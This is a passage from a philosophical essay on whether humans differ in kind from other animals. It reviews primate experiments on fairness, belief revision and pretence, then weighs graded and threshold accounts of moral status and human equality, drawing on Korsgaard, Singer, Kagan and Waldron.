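Korsgaard's claim is compatible with evolution. Philip Kitcher, another contributor to the book, suggests how self-government could have developed. In his account, our ancestors were once "wantons", creatures who followed whichever impulse was strongest. Language let them describe and evaluate plans together, and groups that used this ability to regulate conduct enjoyed more harmony and cooperation. If Kitcher's story is roughly right, the difference between humans and other animals is superficial in Adler's sense, because gradual changes produced it. Korsgaard can accept that, because the woman with the message can stop herself however the ability arose, and that ability makes the demand for an explanation fair.

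### De Waal's tower

De Waal replied by comparing morality to a tower with three floors. The first floor is the moral sentiments, such as empathy and the tendency to return favours, which apes share. The second is the pressure a community puts on its members to behave, and the third is moral judgement and reasoning. Protevi notes that de Waal places the break between humans and other animals in the middle of the second floor. Apes enforce some rules on each other, but their concern for the community as a whole is limited, and they do not reason about right and wrong. De Waal had long held that animals cannot state principles without language, much less debate them.

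De Waal (2014) accepts most of what Korsgaard says about abilities, but he thinks she gives too much weight to the most advanced ones and overlooks those they depend on. He adds that most people are not moral philosophers. In his view, they help because they feel for someone, and they are better at explaining their behaviour afterwards than at thinking it through beforehand. He also cites patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain who can still reason and remember but manage their personal and social lives badly. He sides with David Hume, who saw morality as a product of the emotions and put sympathy first among them.

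These points show that reasoning is not enough for morality, and that people rely on it less than they suppose. Korsgaard can agree with both. A driver who brakes out of habit when a child runs into the road has not deliberated. But if she fails to brake because she is reading a message, people rightly hold her responsible, since she could have asked herself whether she should be reading it then. Responsibility depends on having the ability to examine one's motives, which people have even when they are not using it. De Waal better explains where morality came from, since a creature that felt nothing for others would have little use for that ability. But his tower gives no reason to hold a chimpanzee responsible, and he does not claim that it does.

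### Monkeys and unequal pay

The best-known evidence for an animal sense of fairness comes from brown capuchin monkeys. For *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), Sarah Brosnan and de Waal taught capuchins, seated side by side in pairs, to hand a small rock back to an experimenter in return for food. According to Arab News' *Monkeys Know Life Isn’t Fair, and It’s Not Just Sour Grapes*, the monkeys completed 95 per cent of the exchanges when both received cucumber, 60 per cent when the partner received a grape, which capuchins much prefer, and 20 per cent when the partner got the grape without doing anything for it. Some monkeys threw the cucumber away. Brosnan and de Waal saw this reaction to unequal rewards in all five female pairs but did not find it in males. In their abstract, they suggest that the aversion to unequal rewards may not be uniquely human.

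The monkey may have resented her partner's better treatment, but she may also have been disappointed to get cucumber when grapes were around. Brosnan and de Waal had tested for this by putting the grape in an empty compartment, and the monkeys refused more often then too.

Many laboratories then repeated the experiment with other species, and their results conflicted. In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (2024), Ritov, Völter and colleagues combined the original data from 23 studies, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. They tested whether animals refuse more often when a partner gets a better deal, but the estimated effect was small and statistically uncertain (p = 0.09). Animals did refuse more often when a better reward was on show. In those trials, whether a partner received the better reward made no measurable difference (the estimated effect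 was almost exactly zero).

This is strong but not quite conclusive evidence against the original interpretation. Ritov and colleagues could not obtain the data from every eligible study, and they acknowledge that pooling many species can hide an effect in one of them. They had data on only 43 capuchins, and their estimate for that species is too imprecise to rule out a real effect.

Bonobos may be an exception. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) tested six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo and added data from an earlier study, for a total of nine animals. The odds that a bonobo would complete an exchange were about three times higher when its partner received the same food than when the partner received better food. In a follow-up experiment, either a person or a machine handed out the food. If the bonobos were disappointed in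 the person for withholding the better food, they should have objected when a person handed out the food but not when a machine did. They refused most often when the machine rewarded a partner, which suggests they minded the inequality. Yet they did not object in the same way when a person rewarded the partner, and Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation.

If the bonobos really do mind getting less than others, they have one ingredient of human fairness. That would support de Waal's claim about the lower floors of the tower. It would not bear on normative self-government, because a bonobo can resent its treatment without asking whether its resentment is a good reason to refuse. Even an ape that turned down a grape because its partner had only cucumber might be acting out of sympathy or fear of a quarrel.

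### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Experiments on belief come closer to what Korsgaard has in mind. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island, Uganda, weigh evidence. An experimenter hid food in one of two places, gave a chimpanzee a clue pointing to one of them and let it choose. The chimpanzee then received a clue pointing to the other place and could choose again. The chimpanzees switched much more often when the first clue was the weaker one, and tended to keep their choice when it was the stronger. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract on this research, gives a sample of 15 animals for experiments of this type.

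An animal could do this by following whichever clue impressed it most. Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* describes another experiment, in which chimpanzees saw three boxes, one with strong evidence of food, one with weak evidence and one with none. When the experimenters took away the box with strong evidence, the chimpanzees consistently chose the one with weak evidence, so they had not been attending only to the best clue.

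The most interesting experiment in *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* discredited a clue without supporting the alternative. A chimpanzee heard something rattle in a box and chose that box. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which would explain the rattle, or a leaf, which would not. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, then discovered that it was a picture of an apple stuck to a screen. The 22 chimpanzees were much more likely to switch when the new information discredited the original clue, whether that clue was a sound or a sight.

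Hanna Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that she takes this as evidence that the animals are aware of why they hold a belief. Her co-author Jan Engelmann says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal minds and was not involved, agrees that something reflective is going on but is agnostic about its content, because it is unclear how an animal without language would represent a proposition.

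A simpler explanation is still possible. A chimpanzee may know what sorts of things make boxes rattle. Once it sees the stone, it can infer that the stone made the noise and that the box is less likely to contain food. The leaf could not have made the noise, so food remains likely. This takes good reasoning about stones and boxes, but the chimpanzee need not be thinking about its own beliefs.

Another experiment is harder to explain in this way. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* (2022), Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues let apes and children choose between two boxes with windows, then turned the boxes round. Lenses in the windows made the contents look bigger or smaller, so the new view could contradict the old one. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review of research on whether primates monitor their own thinking, reports that the apes and the five-year-olds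 then peeked in from above before deciding, but the three-year-olds did not. The apes seem to have known that something they had relied on might be wrong.

If chimpanzees can recognise the grounds for their beliefs, Korsgaard cannot treat awareness of one's own grounds as uniquely human. But the experiments concern only grounds for believing that there is food in the box. The chimpanzee wants the food throughout, and the experiments don't lead it to consider whether wanting food is a good reason to take it. The results therefore bear on part of what Korsgaard calls self-consciousness, but not on whether animals are capable of normative self-government.

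We might have learned more from disagreement between chimpanzees, because people usually learn to examine their reasons by having to defend them to someone else. The evidence is mixed. In O'Madagain's study, chimpanzees ignored a partner who pointed to the other box, while children tended to check again. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees changed their choice more often when only a competitor had evidence than when only they did, but the result is only just significant (p = 0.043). Using a better-informed rival's choice as a clue is also different from having to justify one's own choice to that rival. Schleihauf herself thinks humans are special because "we give and ask for reasons".

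It is hard to design a test for normative self-government in apes. If an ape leaves a banana for a hungrier companion, it may be judging that it ought to, but it may also feel sympathy or fear being attacked if it eats the banana. Experimenters would have to rule out every desire that could explain the behaviour, and they cannot ask the ape. The fact that nobody has found self-government in apes is therefore weaker evidence that they lack it than it seems.

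### Pretence, and the case for a discontinuity

Kanzi, a bonobo who communicated by pointing to symbols, provided evidence of another ability that many had thought uniquely human, the ability to represent pretend objects. Bastos and Krupenye, in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (2026), borrowed their method from tea-party experiments with small children. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Bonobos Play Pretend?*, a researcher sat Kanzi in front of two empty, transparent cups, pretended to fill both with juice, and then pretended to empty one. Kanzi had to show where the pretend juice was.

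According to Particle News' *Bonobo Kanzi's Tea-Party Trials Provide First Controlled Evidence of Ape Make-Believe*, Kanzi chose the right cup of pretend juice 34 times out of 50, when guessing would have given him about 25. He did about as well with imaginary grapes. In a further test he chose real juice over pretend juice 14 times out of 18, so he was probably not just confused about which cups were full.

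This evidence comes from a single bonobo, Kanzi, who had an unusual upbringing. Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) reports that he died in March 2025, so nobody can test him again. Kanzi followed a pretence that people had set up. The psychologist Paul Harris told Live Science that it would be a big leap to compare this with the play of two-year-olds, who routinely invent their own pretend scenes.

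The connection with Korsgaard's argument is indirect. A mind that could represent only the present situation could not ask whether to act on a desire, because asking requires thinking of something other than what one is about to do. If Bastos and Krupenye are right, at least one bonobo could represent more than the present situation. The experiment with the cups did not test whether he ever used this ability to examine his own motives.

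The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli made the best-known scientific case against continuity in "Darwin's Mistake" (2008), a review of earlier experiments. They accept that human brains evolved from those of other apes, but deny that human and animal minds differ only in how much they can do. In their view, animals notice relations they can perceive, such as one thing being bigger than another, but only humans can grasp a relation apart from the things it relates and compare it with another relation.

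Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli use the idea of sameness as an example. A child shown two identical apples can match them to two identical shoes rather than to a shoe and a cup. The shoes look nothing like the apples, so she must be comparing the relation within each pair. Pigeons and baboons have learned to tell displays of identical pictures from displays of different ones. But they often do worse when a display contains only a few pictures, which suggests that they respond to how varied the whole display looks. Penn and his colleagues argue that similar explanations account for animals' apparent understanding of causes and other minds.

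When the woman asks whether her anger is a good reason to send the message, she is considering how a motive relates to an action. To judge this by a principle, she has to see that the same relation could hold between someone else's anger and what he does to her. If the claim is right that no other animal can compare relations, then none can apply such a principle, and Korsgaard's difference in kind has a psychological explanation.

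But Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli's case depends on finding a simpler explanation for each success, and later experiments have made this harder. Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported in 2015 that two hooded crows, trained only to match identical items, went on to match pairs by the relation within them. The chimpanzees that discounted a rattle on seeing a stone raise a similar difficulty, since they had to connect the stone with the rattle and the rattle with the food. Perhaps animals can compare a few relations in front of them, while humans can compare relations in almost any subject. Whether that would still be a difference in kind depends on where one draws the threshold. If the 2008 claim fails altogether, Korsgaard loses one explanation of why animals lack self-government, but this would not show that they have it.

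### Moral reasons without responsibility

Korsgaard and de Waal both speak as though the dispute were about whether animals are moral. The philosopher Mark Rowlands, in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), thinks this question conflates moral *agents*, which are responsible for what they do, with moral *subjects*, which sometimes act for moral reasons. He argues that an animal can be a moral subject without being a moral agent.

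Suppose a chimpanzee shares food with a hungry companion because the companion's hunger distresses it, and not in the hope of a favour. Someone's hunger is a good moral reason for giving them food. The chimpanzee is sensitive to that reason and acts on it, although it cannot state the reason or consider whether it is a good one. Because it cannot do these things, nobody should blame it when it keeps the food. People think of small children in much the same way. A two-year-old who brings her teddy bear to her crying brother is being kind, but her parents do not hold her responsible when she doesn't.

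Korsgaard would object that a feeling which merely moves an animal to act is not a reason *for the animal*, because the animal cannot step back from its sympathy and so cannot control it. Rowlands asks how reflection would provide that control. The woman with the harsh message notices her anger and rejects it as a reason, but she may do so because she is afraid of her manager. If a feeling can control her, so can a thought about that feeling, and adding thoughts about that thought will not help. Rowlands calls the belief that it would help "the miracle of the meta".

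This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that reflection exempts people from causation, but it is weaker against a more modest version of Korsgaard's view. The woman's second thought also has causes, but it lets her consider things she overlooked in her anger, such as whether the colleague deserved the message. The cat cannot do this, and that difference is enough to explain why people ask the woman to justify herself. Rowlands, too, denies that animals are responsible.

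His middle category therefore weakens the claim that only humans are moral, without affecting the claim about responsibility. Chimpanzees may deserve more credit than Korsgaard gives them, but they are still not accountable for their actions.

### Responsible, but not more important

Kant thought that the difference also determined what animals are worth. He classed them as things because they are not rational, so on his view a man who tortures a dog does not wrong the dog. He held that people should still avoid cruelty to animals because it dulls their sympathy for other people.

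Korsgaard kept Kant's account of what is special about humans but rejected this conclusion, first in a Tanner lecture and then in a book, *Fellow Creatures* (2018). As she explains in the lecture, Kant identified our humanity with our rational nature and said we must never use humanity merely as a means. She asks what people are claiming when they demand to be treated as ends. A prisoner who protests against torture wants others to recognise that her pain matters. She can protest because she is rational, but the pain matters to her because she is an animal, a living creature for whom things can go well or badly, and it would hurt just as much if she could not put a principle into words.

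From here Korsgaard reasons as Kant did. When people pursue what is good for them and expect others to respect it, they treat it as worth having simply because it is good for someone. What is good for a dog is also good for someone, so people cannot consistently claim this respect for themselves and refuse it to the dog. In *Interacting with Animals*, she likewise starts her account of the natural good from the fact that human beings are animals.

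Korsgaard's argument separates those who make the moral law from those it protects, two groups that Kant assumed were the same. A parliament can protect children by banning child labour even though children cannot vote. In Korsgaard's view, rational beings legislate for each other and also for creatures that cannot take part. This answers the question that the status reading of Kant leaves open about those who suffer under a principle they could never adopt.

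A stricter Kantian will reply that obligation must be mutual. The prisoner and her guard can make demands on each other, but the dog cannot promise anything in return. An infant cannot promise anything either, yet few Kantians would let the guard torture one. To protect the infant, they would have to appeal to her potential or her kind, and then they face McMahan's objections.

In the 2018 book Korsgaard goes further and denies that humans are more important than other animals. She argues that nothing is important unless it is important *to* someone. A human life matters enormously to the person living it, but a rabbit's life also matters to the rabbit. To claim that humans simply matter more, one would need a point of view that belongs to nobody. She also denies that being moral makes humans superior. A rabbit can neither meet moral standards nor fall short of them, so it cannot rank below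 people by those standards.

Cavalieri (2007), in *A Critical Notice on a Book on Primates and Philosophers*, had already challenged the idea that the superior moral worth of humans could survive evidence like de Waal's. Korsgaard reaches a similar conclusion without giving up the difference in kind. She can say that only humans are responsible for what they do and still hold that a dog's suffering counts for its own sake. Adler had feared that nobody could distinguish persons from things unless humans differed radically from animals. Korsgaard's account distinguishes beings that answer for their actions from beings that do not, but it does not class animals as things.

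Korsgaard's claim about importance is more doubtful than her claim that animals count. Even if everything important is important to someone, we can still compare how much different creatures stand to lose. A woman who dies at thirty loses her plans, her friendships and the chance to see her children grow up, all of which matter to her. A rabbit loses the grass and the company of other rabbits. Korsgaard can reply that the rabbit, too, loses everything it has. But if a single dose of a drug could save either the woman or the rabbit, almost everyone would give it to the woman. They may do so because they think she has more to lose, without adopting a point of view that belongs to nobody.

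## Moral status by degree and the problem of human equality

Someone might give the drug to the woman rather than the rabbit because they believe she would lose more by dying, or because they believe her interests would count for more even if both stood to lose exactly the same. Only the second belief is a claim about moral weight, which is how much a being's interests count relative to those of others.

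On a graded view of moral status, a being's moral weight depends on its characteristics. Humans also have these characteristics to different degrees, which makes it hard to say that all humans have equal moral status.

### Like interests, whoever has them

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer holds that moral weight does not vary at all. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1989) starts from the campaigns of black Americans and women for equality. In his view, these campaigners did not have to prove that everyone has the same abilities, which is plainly false. If equality depended on equal intelligence, one well-designed test could refute it. Singer therefore treats equality as a rule to give the same weight to like interests, whoever has them. He cites Thomas Jefferson's remark that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord over anyone else's property or person. Singer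 argues that if intelligence has no bearing on how much a woman's pain counts, it has no bearing on how much a pig's pain counts either.

Singer's view allows us to treat pigs and people differently, since pigs have no interest in voting, for example. A slap that would make a baby scream may hardly bother a horse, so slapping the baby is worse. But a blow that hurt the horse as much would be just as bad. Singer can also give the drug to the woman, because she has more to lose, but he can't say that her headache matters more than an equally bad headache in a rabbit.

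Singer's rule of equal consideration of interests secures one valuable kind of human equality, since nobody's pain counts for less because she is slow or uneducated. It offers less protection where lives are at stake. If death is bad because of what it takes away, a man with few prospects and a failing memory may lose less by dying than a talented student would. A doctor with only one dose of a lifesaving drug would then have a reason to give it to the student. This would be consistent with Singer's rule, which gives equal weight to equal interests, because the student would have a greater interest in surviving.

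### What Rachels took from Darwin

In *Created from Animals* (1990), the American philosopher James Rachels argued that Darwin's theory leaves human dignity without support. By dignity he meant the traditional idea that human life is sacred, or at least specially important, while the lives of other animals matter much less. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have had two main reasons for believing in human dignity: that God made humans in his image, and that only humans are rational.
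2. Natural selection explains how humans came to exist without any plan that had them in view, which undermines the belief about God's image.
3. Humans and other animals share their mental powers to different degrees, so rationality does not belong to humans alone.
4. Unless somebody finds a better reason, we should give up the belief in a dignity that only humans have.
5. We should then decide how to treat individuals by looking at their own characteristics, and not at the group they belong to.

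Rachels argued that biology can remove the reasons for a moral belief, not that a moral conclusion follows from biology alone. Similarly, jurors who learn that the only witness was out of town no longer have a reason to convict, even though the news does not prove the defendant innocent.

Rachels thought the doctrine that humans are made in God's image requires a God who intended humans in particular, and that natural selection gives no evidence of such an intention. This argument is open to challenge. Many believers accept evolution and think God works through it, and if the image is an office, as Middleton argues, God could appoint a creature to it whatever its ancestry. A believer can also agree with Rachels about natural selection and have other grounds for her faith. His argument is stronger against people who base human dignity on the claim that only humans are rational, although Korsgaard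 could accept nearly all of his evidence and still point to normative self-government.

Rachels called his positive view moral individualism. It does not require an overall ranking, because whether a difference matters depends on the treatment in question. A university can reject a chimpanzee because it cannot read, but that is no reason to infect it with hepatitis, since the disease would harm it just as much if it could read. Rachels thought that the complexity of a creature's mental life does matter when the treatment in question is killing.

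McMahan, himself an individualist, concluded in his 2005 essay that none of the arguments he had examined gives people a moral reason to treat animals less well than humans whose capacities and potential are no higher. People who accept this can become consistent by treating the animals better or by treating the humans worse. Rachels wanted animals treated better, but, uncomfortably for individualists, someone else could start from his principle and argue for treating those humans worse.

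### Kagan's hierarchy

The philosopher Shelly Kagan has worked out the graded view in most detail. Kagan (2016), in the lectures *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, published as a book in 2019, proposes that animals differ from people, and from one another, in how much their lives, goods and rights matter. He thus rejects Singer's claim that pain counts the same whoever feels it. Kagan (2018), in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, calls the idea that people and animals have the same status the most important rival to his own view.

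Kagan's best argument against this rival concerns fairness. Many people think that the worse off someone is, the stronger her claim to help. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary human life contains 100 units of well-being and the best possible mouse life contains 5. If mice had the same status as people, every mouse would be far worse off than almost every human, and fairness would require us to spend heavily on improving the lives of mice, ahead of most poor people. Hardly anyone believes this. Kagan argues that a mouse has a weaker claim to well-being because it has a lower status. If its status is one-twentieth of a person's, a mouse with 5 units has as much, relative to its claim, as a person with 100.

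Kagan also argues from agency, roughly the ability to have aims and act on them. A person can have preferences about her whole life and organise decades around them, whereas a dog's preferences hardly extend beyond the day. If agency is what makes a being count, it is natural to infer that beings with far more of it count for more.

*All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020), a review essay on Kagan's book, rejects two of his central premises, that moral standing ultimately rests on agency and that equal status would demand too much of people. The objection about agency is serious, because a creature that could suffer but could not plan would still seem to matter, and its inability to plan would not make its pain milder. The demands a moral view makes on us are also poor evidence that it is false, since slaveholders could have made the same complaint about abolition. But Kagan's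 example does not depend wholly on these demands. Even if helping mice took little effort, few people would think it *unfair* that mice have worse lives than people. A defender of equal status has to explain this some other way, perhaps by arguing that fairness applies only among those who share a society.

Another objection, from the philosopher Nicolas Delon, is that Kagan counts a being's capacity for welfare twice. Suppose a dog would lose 10 units of well-being by dying and a person would lose 500. The person's loss is already 50 times as large because her life can contain so much more well-being. If we then multiply the dog's loss by 0.2 because of its lower capacities, it falls to 2, and the person's death becomes 250 times as bad as the dog's. Delon accepts that the strength of our obligations to different animals may vary with their capacity for welfare, but he denies that the same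 capacity can also determine how much their interests count. Kagan can reply that status also depends on other things, such as autonomy, but this helps only if autonomy matters in some way beyond improving the life of the one who has it.

Kagan defends a limited hierarchy of moral status, in which people stand above animals, and some animals above others, but all people have the same status. Since he bases status on capacities that also vary among people, he needs a reason not to rank people too, and the one he gives is practical. He argues that moral rules have to suit creatures with our limited knowledge and motivation, and that nobody could weigh every individual's capacities before acting. The rules should therefore recognise only a few broad levels of status, with all people on the same level.

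### Five beings and three rules

Invented scores can illustrate the problem of human equality. Suppose scientists could measure how well a being reasons and directs its own life. Ada, who has a profound cognitive impairment, scores 5, and a dog scores 10. Ben, an ordinary adult, scores 60. Clara, who is unusually able, scores 90, and a visitor from another planet scores 900.

One could turn these scores into moral weights in several ways. A proportional rule divides each score by 60, so Ben's weight is 1. A threshold rule gives a weight of 1 to everyone who scores 50 or more and 0.2 to everyone else. A rule with broad steps gives a weight of 0.2 for scores under 20, 0.5 for scores from 20 up to 50, 1 for scores from 50 up to 500, and 3 for anything higher.

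| Being | Score | Proportional | Threshold | Broad steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Dog | 10 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clara | 90 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Visitor | 900 | 15 | 1 | 3 |

To compare harms, we multiply the size of each harm by the weight of whoever suffers it. Suppose all five face an hour of the same pain, which is 10 units bad. For Singer, it counts as 10 in every case. Under the proportional rule, it counts as 10 for Ben and 15 for Clara, so a nurse with one painkiller should always give it to Clara rather than Ben. The visitor's hour counts as 150, more than the same hour suffered by fourteen people like Ben.

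Adler feared that this kind of ranking would follow if humans differed from animals only in degree, because abler people could then treat others as people treat animals. In his view, a principled defence of human rights needs a moral premise, that one ought not to use persons merely as means, and a factual premise, that humans are persons and animals are things. The factual premise fails if humans and animals differ only in degree.

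Part of this follows from the figures. If a lifeboat had one free place, Clara would always get it, and an elite deciding whom to save in an emergency could appeal to the rule. But Ben still has two-thirds of Clara's weight. She could not justify enslaving him for her convenience, because his loss, even after the discount, would be much greater than her gain. Adler's premise that Ben counts for less therefore does not imply that Clara may treat him as people treat animals. A defender of degrees can add that much of what people do to animals is wrong by the same calculation, since a dog's pain still counts for something.

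Even so, anyone who adopts the proportional rule gives up human equality. Clara would take priority whenever she and Ben had the same claim, and his disadvantage would add up over a lifetime of queues, complaints and hospital beds.

The threshold and the broad steps both make Ben and Clara equals, but Ada still counts for no more than the dog. Most philosophers who want to protect her appeal to something other than her score, such as her membership of a rational kind. Kagan suggests that someone like Ada may have a somewhat higher status than an animal with similar abilities because she *could have been* a person, had she developed differently. This would put her above the dog but would not make her Ben's equal.

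The two rules also treat animals differently. A chimpanzee that scored 30 would count for 0.2 under the threshold rule and 0.5 under the step rule. People already think somewhat in steps. Adler read his audience a press report from March 1966 that the Soviet government had banned the killing of dolphins because their brains were "strikingly close to our own".

Kagan's practical case for steps makes human equality depend partly on our ignorance. If we had a cheap and accurate test of people's capacities, as Adler's imaginary elite did, we would lose one reason for ignoring the difference between Ben and Clara. Kagan could reply, probably rightly, that people would abuse the test. But most believers in equality think Ben would be Clara's equal even if honest officials had measured them both.

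Adler looked for a basis for equality that does not come in degrees. In the second half of his lecture, *The difference it makes, part 2*, he based the duty to treat people as ends on free choice, through which a person directs his own life and is "master of himself". If free choice is all or nothing, everyone who has it has it equally. But on his view of free choice, equality would then depend on the immaterial factor. The proposal also excludes Ada and all infants, since they do not direct their own lives.

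### Points inside a circle

The American political philosopher John Rawls tried to show that people who differ in degree can be equals in an ordinary sense. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he observed that some points inside a circle lie nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. He called being inside the circle a range property. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron illustrates the idea with two places in New Jersey. Hoboken is just across the river from New York and Princeton is well inland, but both are equally in the state.

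Rawls based equality on moral personality, the capacity to have a conception of one's own good and a sense of justice. Some people have a finer sense of justice than others, but he held that everyone who reaches the minimum has the same claim to just treatment. He included capacities that have yet to develop, so children qualify. He thought moral personality was enough for equal justice but did not insist that it was necessary, so someone who lacks it might still be owed equal justice.

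Ben and Clara both score at least 50, and neither has that property more than the other. But Clara scores higher, and Rawls needs a reason for basing status on the property they share instead of on the score. Richard Arneson presses this objection in "What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?" (1999). If the capacity to reason gives people their worth, more of it should give them more worth. If having more makes no difference, it is hard to see why reaching 50 should give them any. The threshold also looks arbitrary, because a woman who scores 51 is much more like a man who scores 49 than she is like Clara, yet the rule gives her the same status as Clara. Arneson has not concluded that people are unequal, and in the title of a later essay he calls basic equality "neither acceptable nor rejectable".

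Ebert (2020), in *Ethics after Darwin*, uses a thought experiment from the biologist Richard Dawkins to illustrate the difficulty. You place a photograph of yourself on a table, then one of your father on top of it, then one of his father, and so on for about 185 million generations. The last picture shows a fish. If there is a community of moral equals, one of the ancestors in the pile, whom Ebert calls Adam, must have been its first member. If Adam and his father stood in front of us, we could not tell which of them was more like us, yet killing Adam would be a far more serious wrong. Like the boundary of baldness, this one is vague, but much more depends on it because it would determine how much protection someone has against being killed.

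Ebert objects that any choice of threshold is arbitrary and that a threshold treats almost identical beings very differently. A small change to the rule fixes the second problem. If weight rises in proportion to the score until it reaches 1 at a score of 50, and then stays there, a being that scores 49 counts for 0.98 and one that scores 51 counts for 1. Adam's father then has almost as much protection as his son. This works for weights, but less well for rights that people either have or lack, such as the right to vote. It also leaves Arneson's question open, because it doesn't explain why weight stops rising at 50.

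Ebert wants to preserve equality, so he looks for a property that is morally important and all-or-nothing. He proposes phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being. He thinks it might have appeared in evolution from one generation to the next. If he is right, Ada, Ben and Clara are equals, and no test of ability could show otherwise. But it is very uncertain whether consciousness appeared so suddenly, and it may have come in degrees. The dog is presumably conscious too, so it would be Ben's equal. Ebert welcomes this and concludes that people should stop eating conscious animals, but his proposal does not support the view that humans are both equal to one another and above the animals.

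### Refusing to look

In "Respect and the Basis of Equality" (2011), Ian Carter answers Arneson by giving a separate moral reason to ignore differences above the threshold. In his view, respecting a person means declining to examine how well she reasons and chooses, once it is clear that she can do these things at all. He calls this opacity respect because it involves treating people as opaque.

Suppose a ministry wrote to Ben that it would give his complaint two-thirds of the attention it gave Clara's, because he reasons less well. The letter would insult him even if the ministry had measured his reasoning correctly. Clara might also resent it, since officials had assessed her abilities too. Carter can say that the assessment itself is wrong, and this explains why a range property is the right basis for equality. Meeting the minimum matters because it shows that there is an agent to respect.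 To measure people's abilities more precisely, officials would have to make inquiries that respect forbids.

One difficulty is that people assess one another's reasoning all the time. Examiners grade it, employers hire for it, and doctors have to judge whether a patient understands an operation well enough to consent. Carter therefore limits opacity respect to certain relationships, above all the one between a state and its citizens. Within those limits the idea is convincing, and it explains well why every adult has one vote. But it supports political equality better than equality of worth in general, since it would not obviously stop a private rescuer from taking Clara into the lifeboat first.

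A critic may also object that a difference still exists when people decline to look at it. If Clara really matters more than Ben, people who refuse to look are being tactful, but they are treating the two wrongly. Carter's best reply depends on what moral status is. Delon describes it as the treatment that moral agents owe to a being. On that definition, Ben has no moral status apart from what moral agents owe him. If everyone owes him and Clara the same respect, and that respect rules out ranking them, then they have the same status.

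### Waldron's two kinds of equality

Waldron's *One Another's Equals* (2017) is the fullest recent defence of human equality. He defends both continuous equality, the claim that there are no major differences of status among human beings, and distinctive equality, which adds that humans share a status above that of other animals. Someone could accept only the first and think that dogs have the same status as humans, much as Singer does.

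He discusses Hastings Rashdall, an English philosopher and clergyman, to show that people have seriously held the opposing view. In 1907 Rashdall wrote that the well-being of vast numbers of Chinese and black people, and perhaps their existence, might have to give way to a higher life for a smaller number of white people. Rashdall counted everyone's good, including that of the people he would sacrifice, but he weighted it, as in the proportional rule, and his weights reflected the prejudices of his time. His example is a strong practical argument against letting anyone assign the scores.

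The older meaning of dignity shows how equality and superiority can go together. In ancient Rome, *dignitas* belonged to holders of high office, such as senators and consuls, and brought a duty to behave in a way that suited the office. The French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 still used "dignities" to mean public offices, but opened them to all citizens according to ability. In earlier work, Waldron proposed that modern human dignity is high rank of this sort, extended to everyone. Toscano (2011) builds on this proposal in *Human Dignity as High Moral Status*. He holds that dignity is a high moral status rather than a special kind of value, and that it is made up of rights that guarantee a great deal of inviolability and respect. A rank can be the same for all who hold it and still be higher than other ranks. This makes distinctive equality coherent, but it does not explain why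 all humans, and only humans, hold the rank.

Waldron bases human equality on the capacities to reason, to act morally, to direct one's own life and to love. He treats each as a range property and considers them over a whole life, including infancy and old age. He thinks we should move back and forth between people's differences within the range and what they have in common, which he calls scintillation. A judge, for example, has to consider closely how well a defendant understood what he was doing, but also has to remember that the court must explain itself to him just as it must to the cleverest person in the room. This makes Waldron's account more realistic than one on which judges must ignore such differences.

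It is less clear that Waldron can keep humans above the animals on the same basis. He needs the distance between humans and other animals to be large enough to make the differences among humans look small. The invented scores partly fit this, since 50 points separate the dog from Ben and only 30 separate Ben from Clara. But Ada is on the dog's side of the gap, and Waldron counts her with other humans by treating her condition as a misfortune in the development of a human life, which raises the problems about kinds that McMahan identified. Extinction also widened the gap. And if a large gap is enough to establish a higher rank, the visitor has a better claim to one than we do, because it is 810 points above Clara, a distance that makes the 80 points between Clara and the dog look small.

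### Beings far above us

Philosophers now consider beings greater than humans, long a subject only for theologians, because people may one day enhance their own minds or build artificial ones. In Persuasion's *What the Pope Is Telling Us* (2026), Tomer Persico of the Shalom Hartman Institute uses this possibility to argue against secular accounts of dignity. If dignity rests on a mental capacity such as intelligence, he argues, a more intelligent system has a stronger claim to it than we do. He recalls that Google's co-founder Larry Page allegedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for preferring a future in which humans survive. Persico thinks this accusation works only against someone who already accepts that the worth of humans and machines can be measured on the same scale.

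Persico is right about the proportional rule, under which the visitor counts for ten times as much as Clara. People who justify harnessing a dog on the grounds that they are six times as able should be especially worried, because the visitor is more than six times as able as any of them. But his argument fails if status depends on reaching a threshold. Ben and the visitor are both past 50, and the visitor's other 850 points don't add to its status, just as Clara's extra 30 don't add to hers.

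In "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009), Allen Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold that people pass by being able to give reasons, respond to them and be accountable for what they do. Enhanced people might do all this better without becoming more than persons, just as a brilliant lawyer is not more of a person than her client. Buchanan also asks for an example of a capacity that would raise a being above persons as persons stand above animals, and doubts that anyone has provided one.

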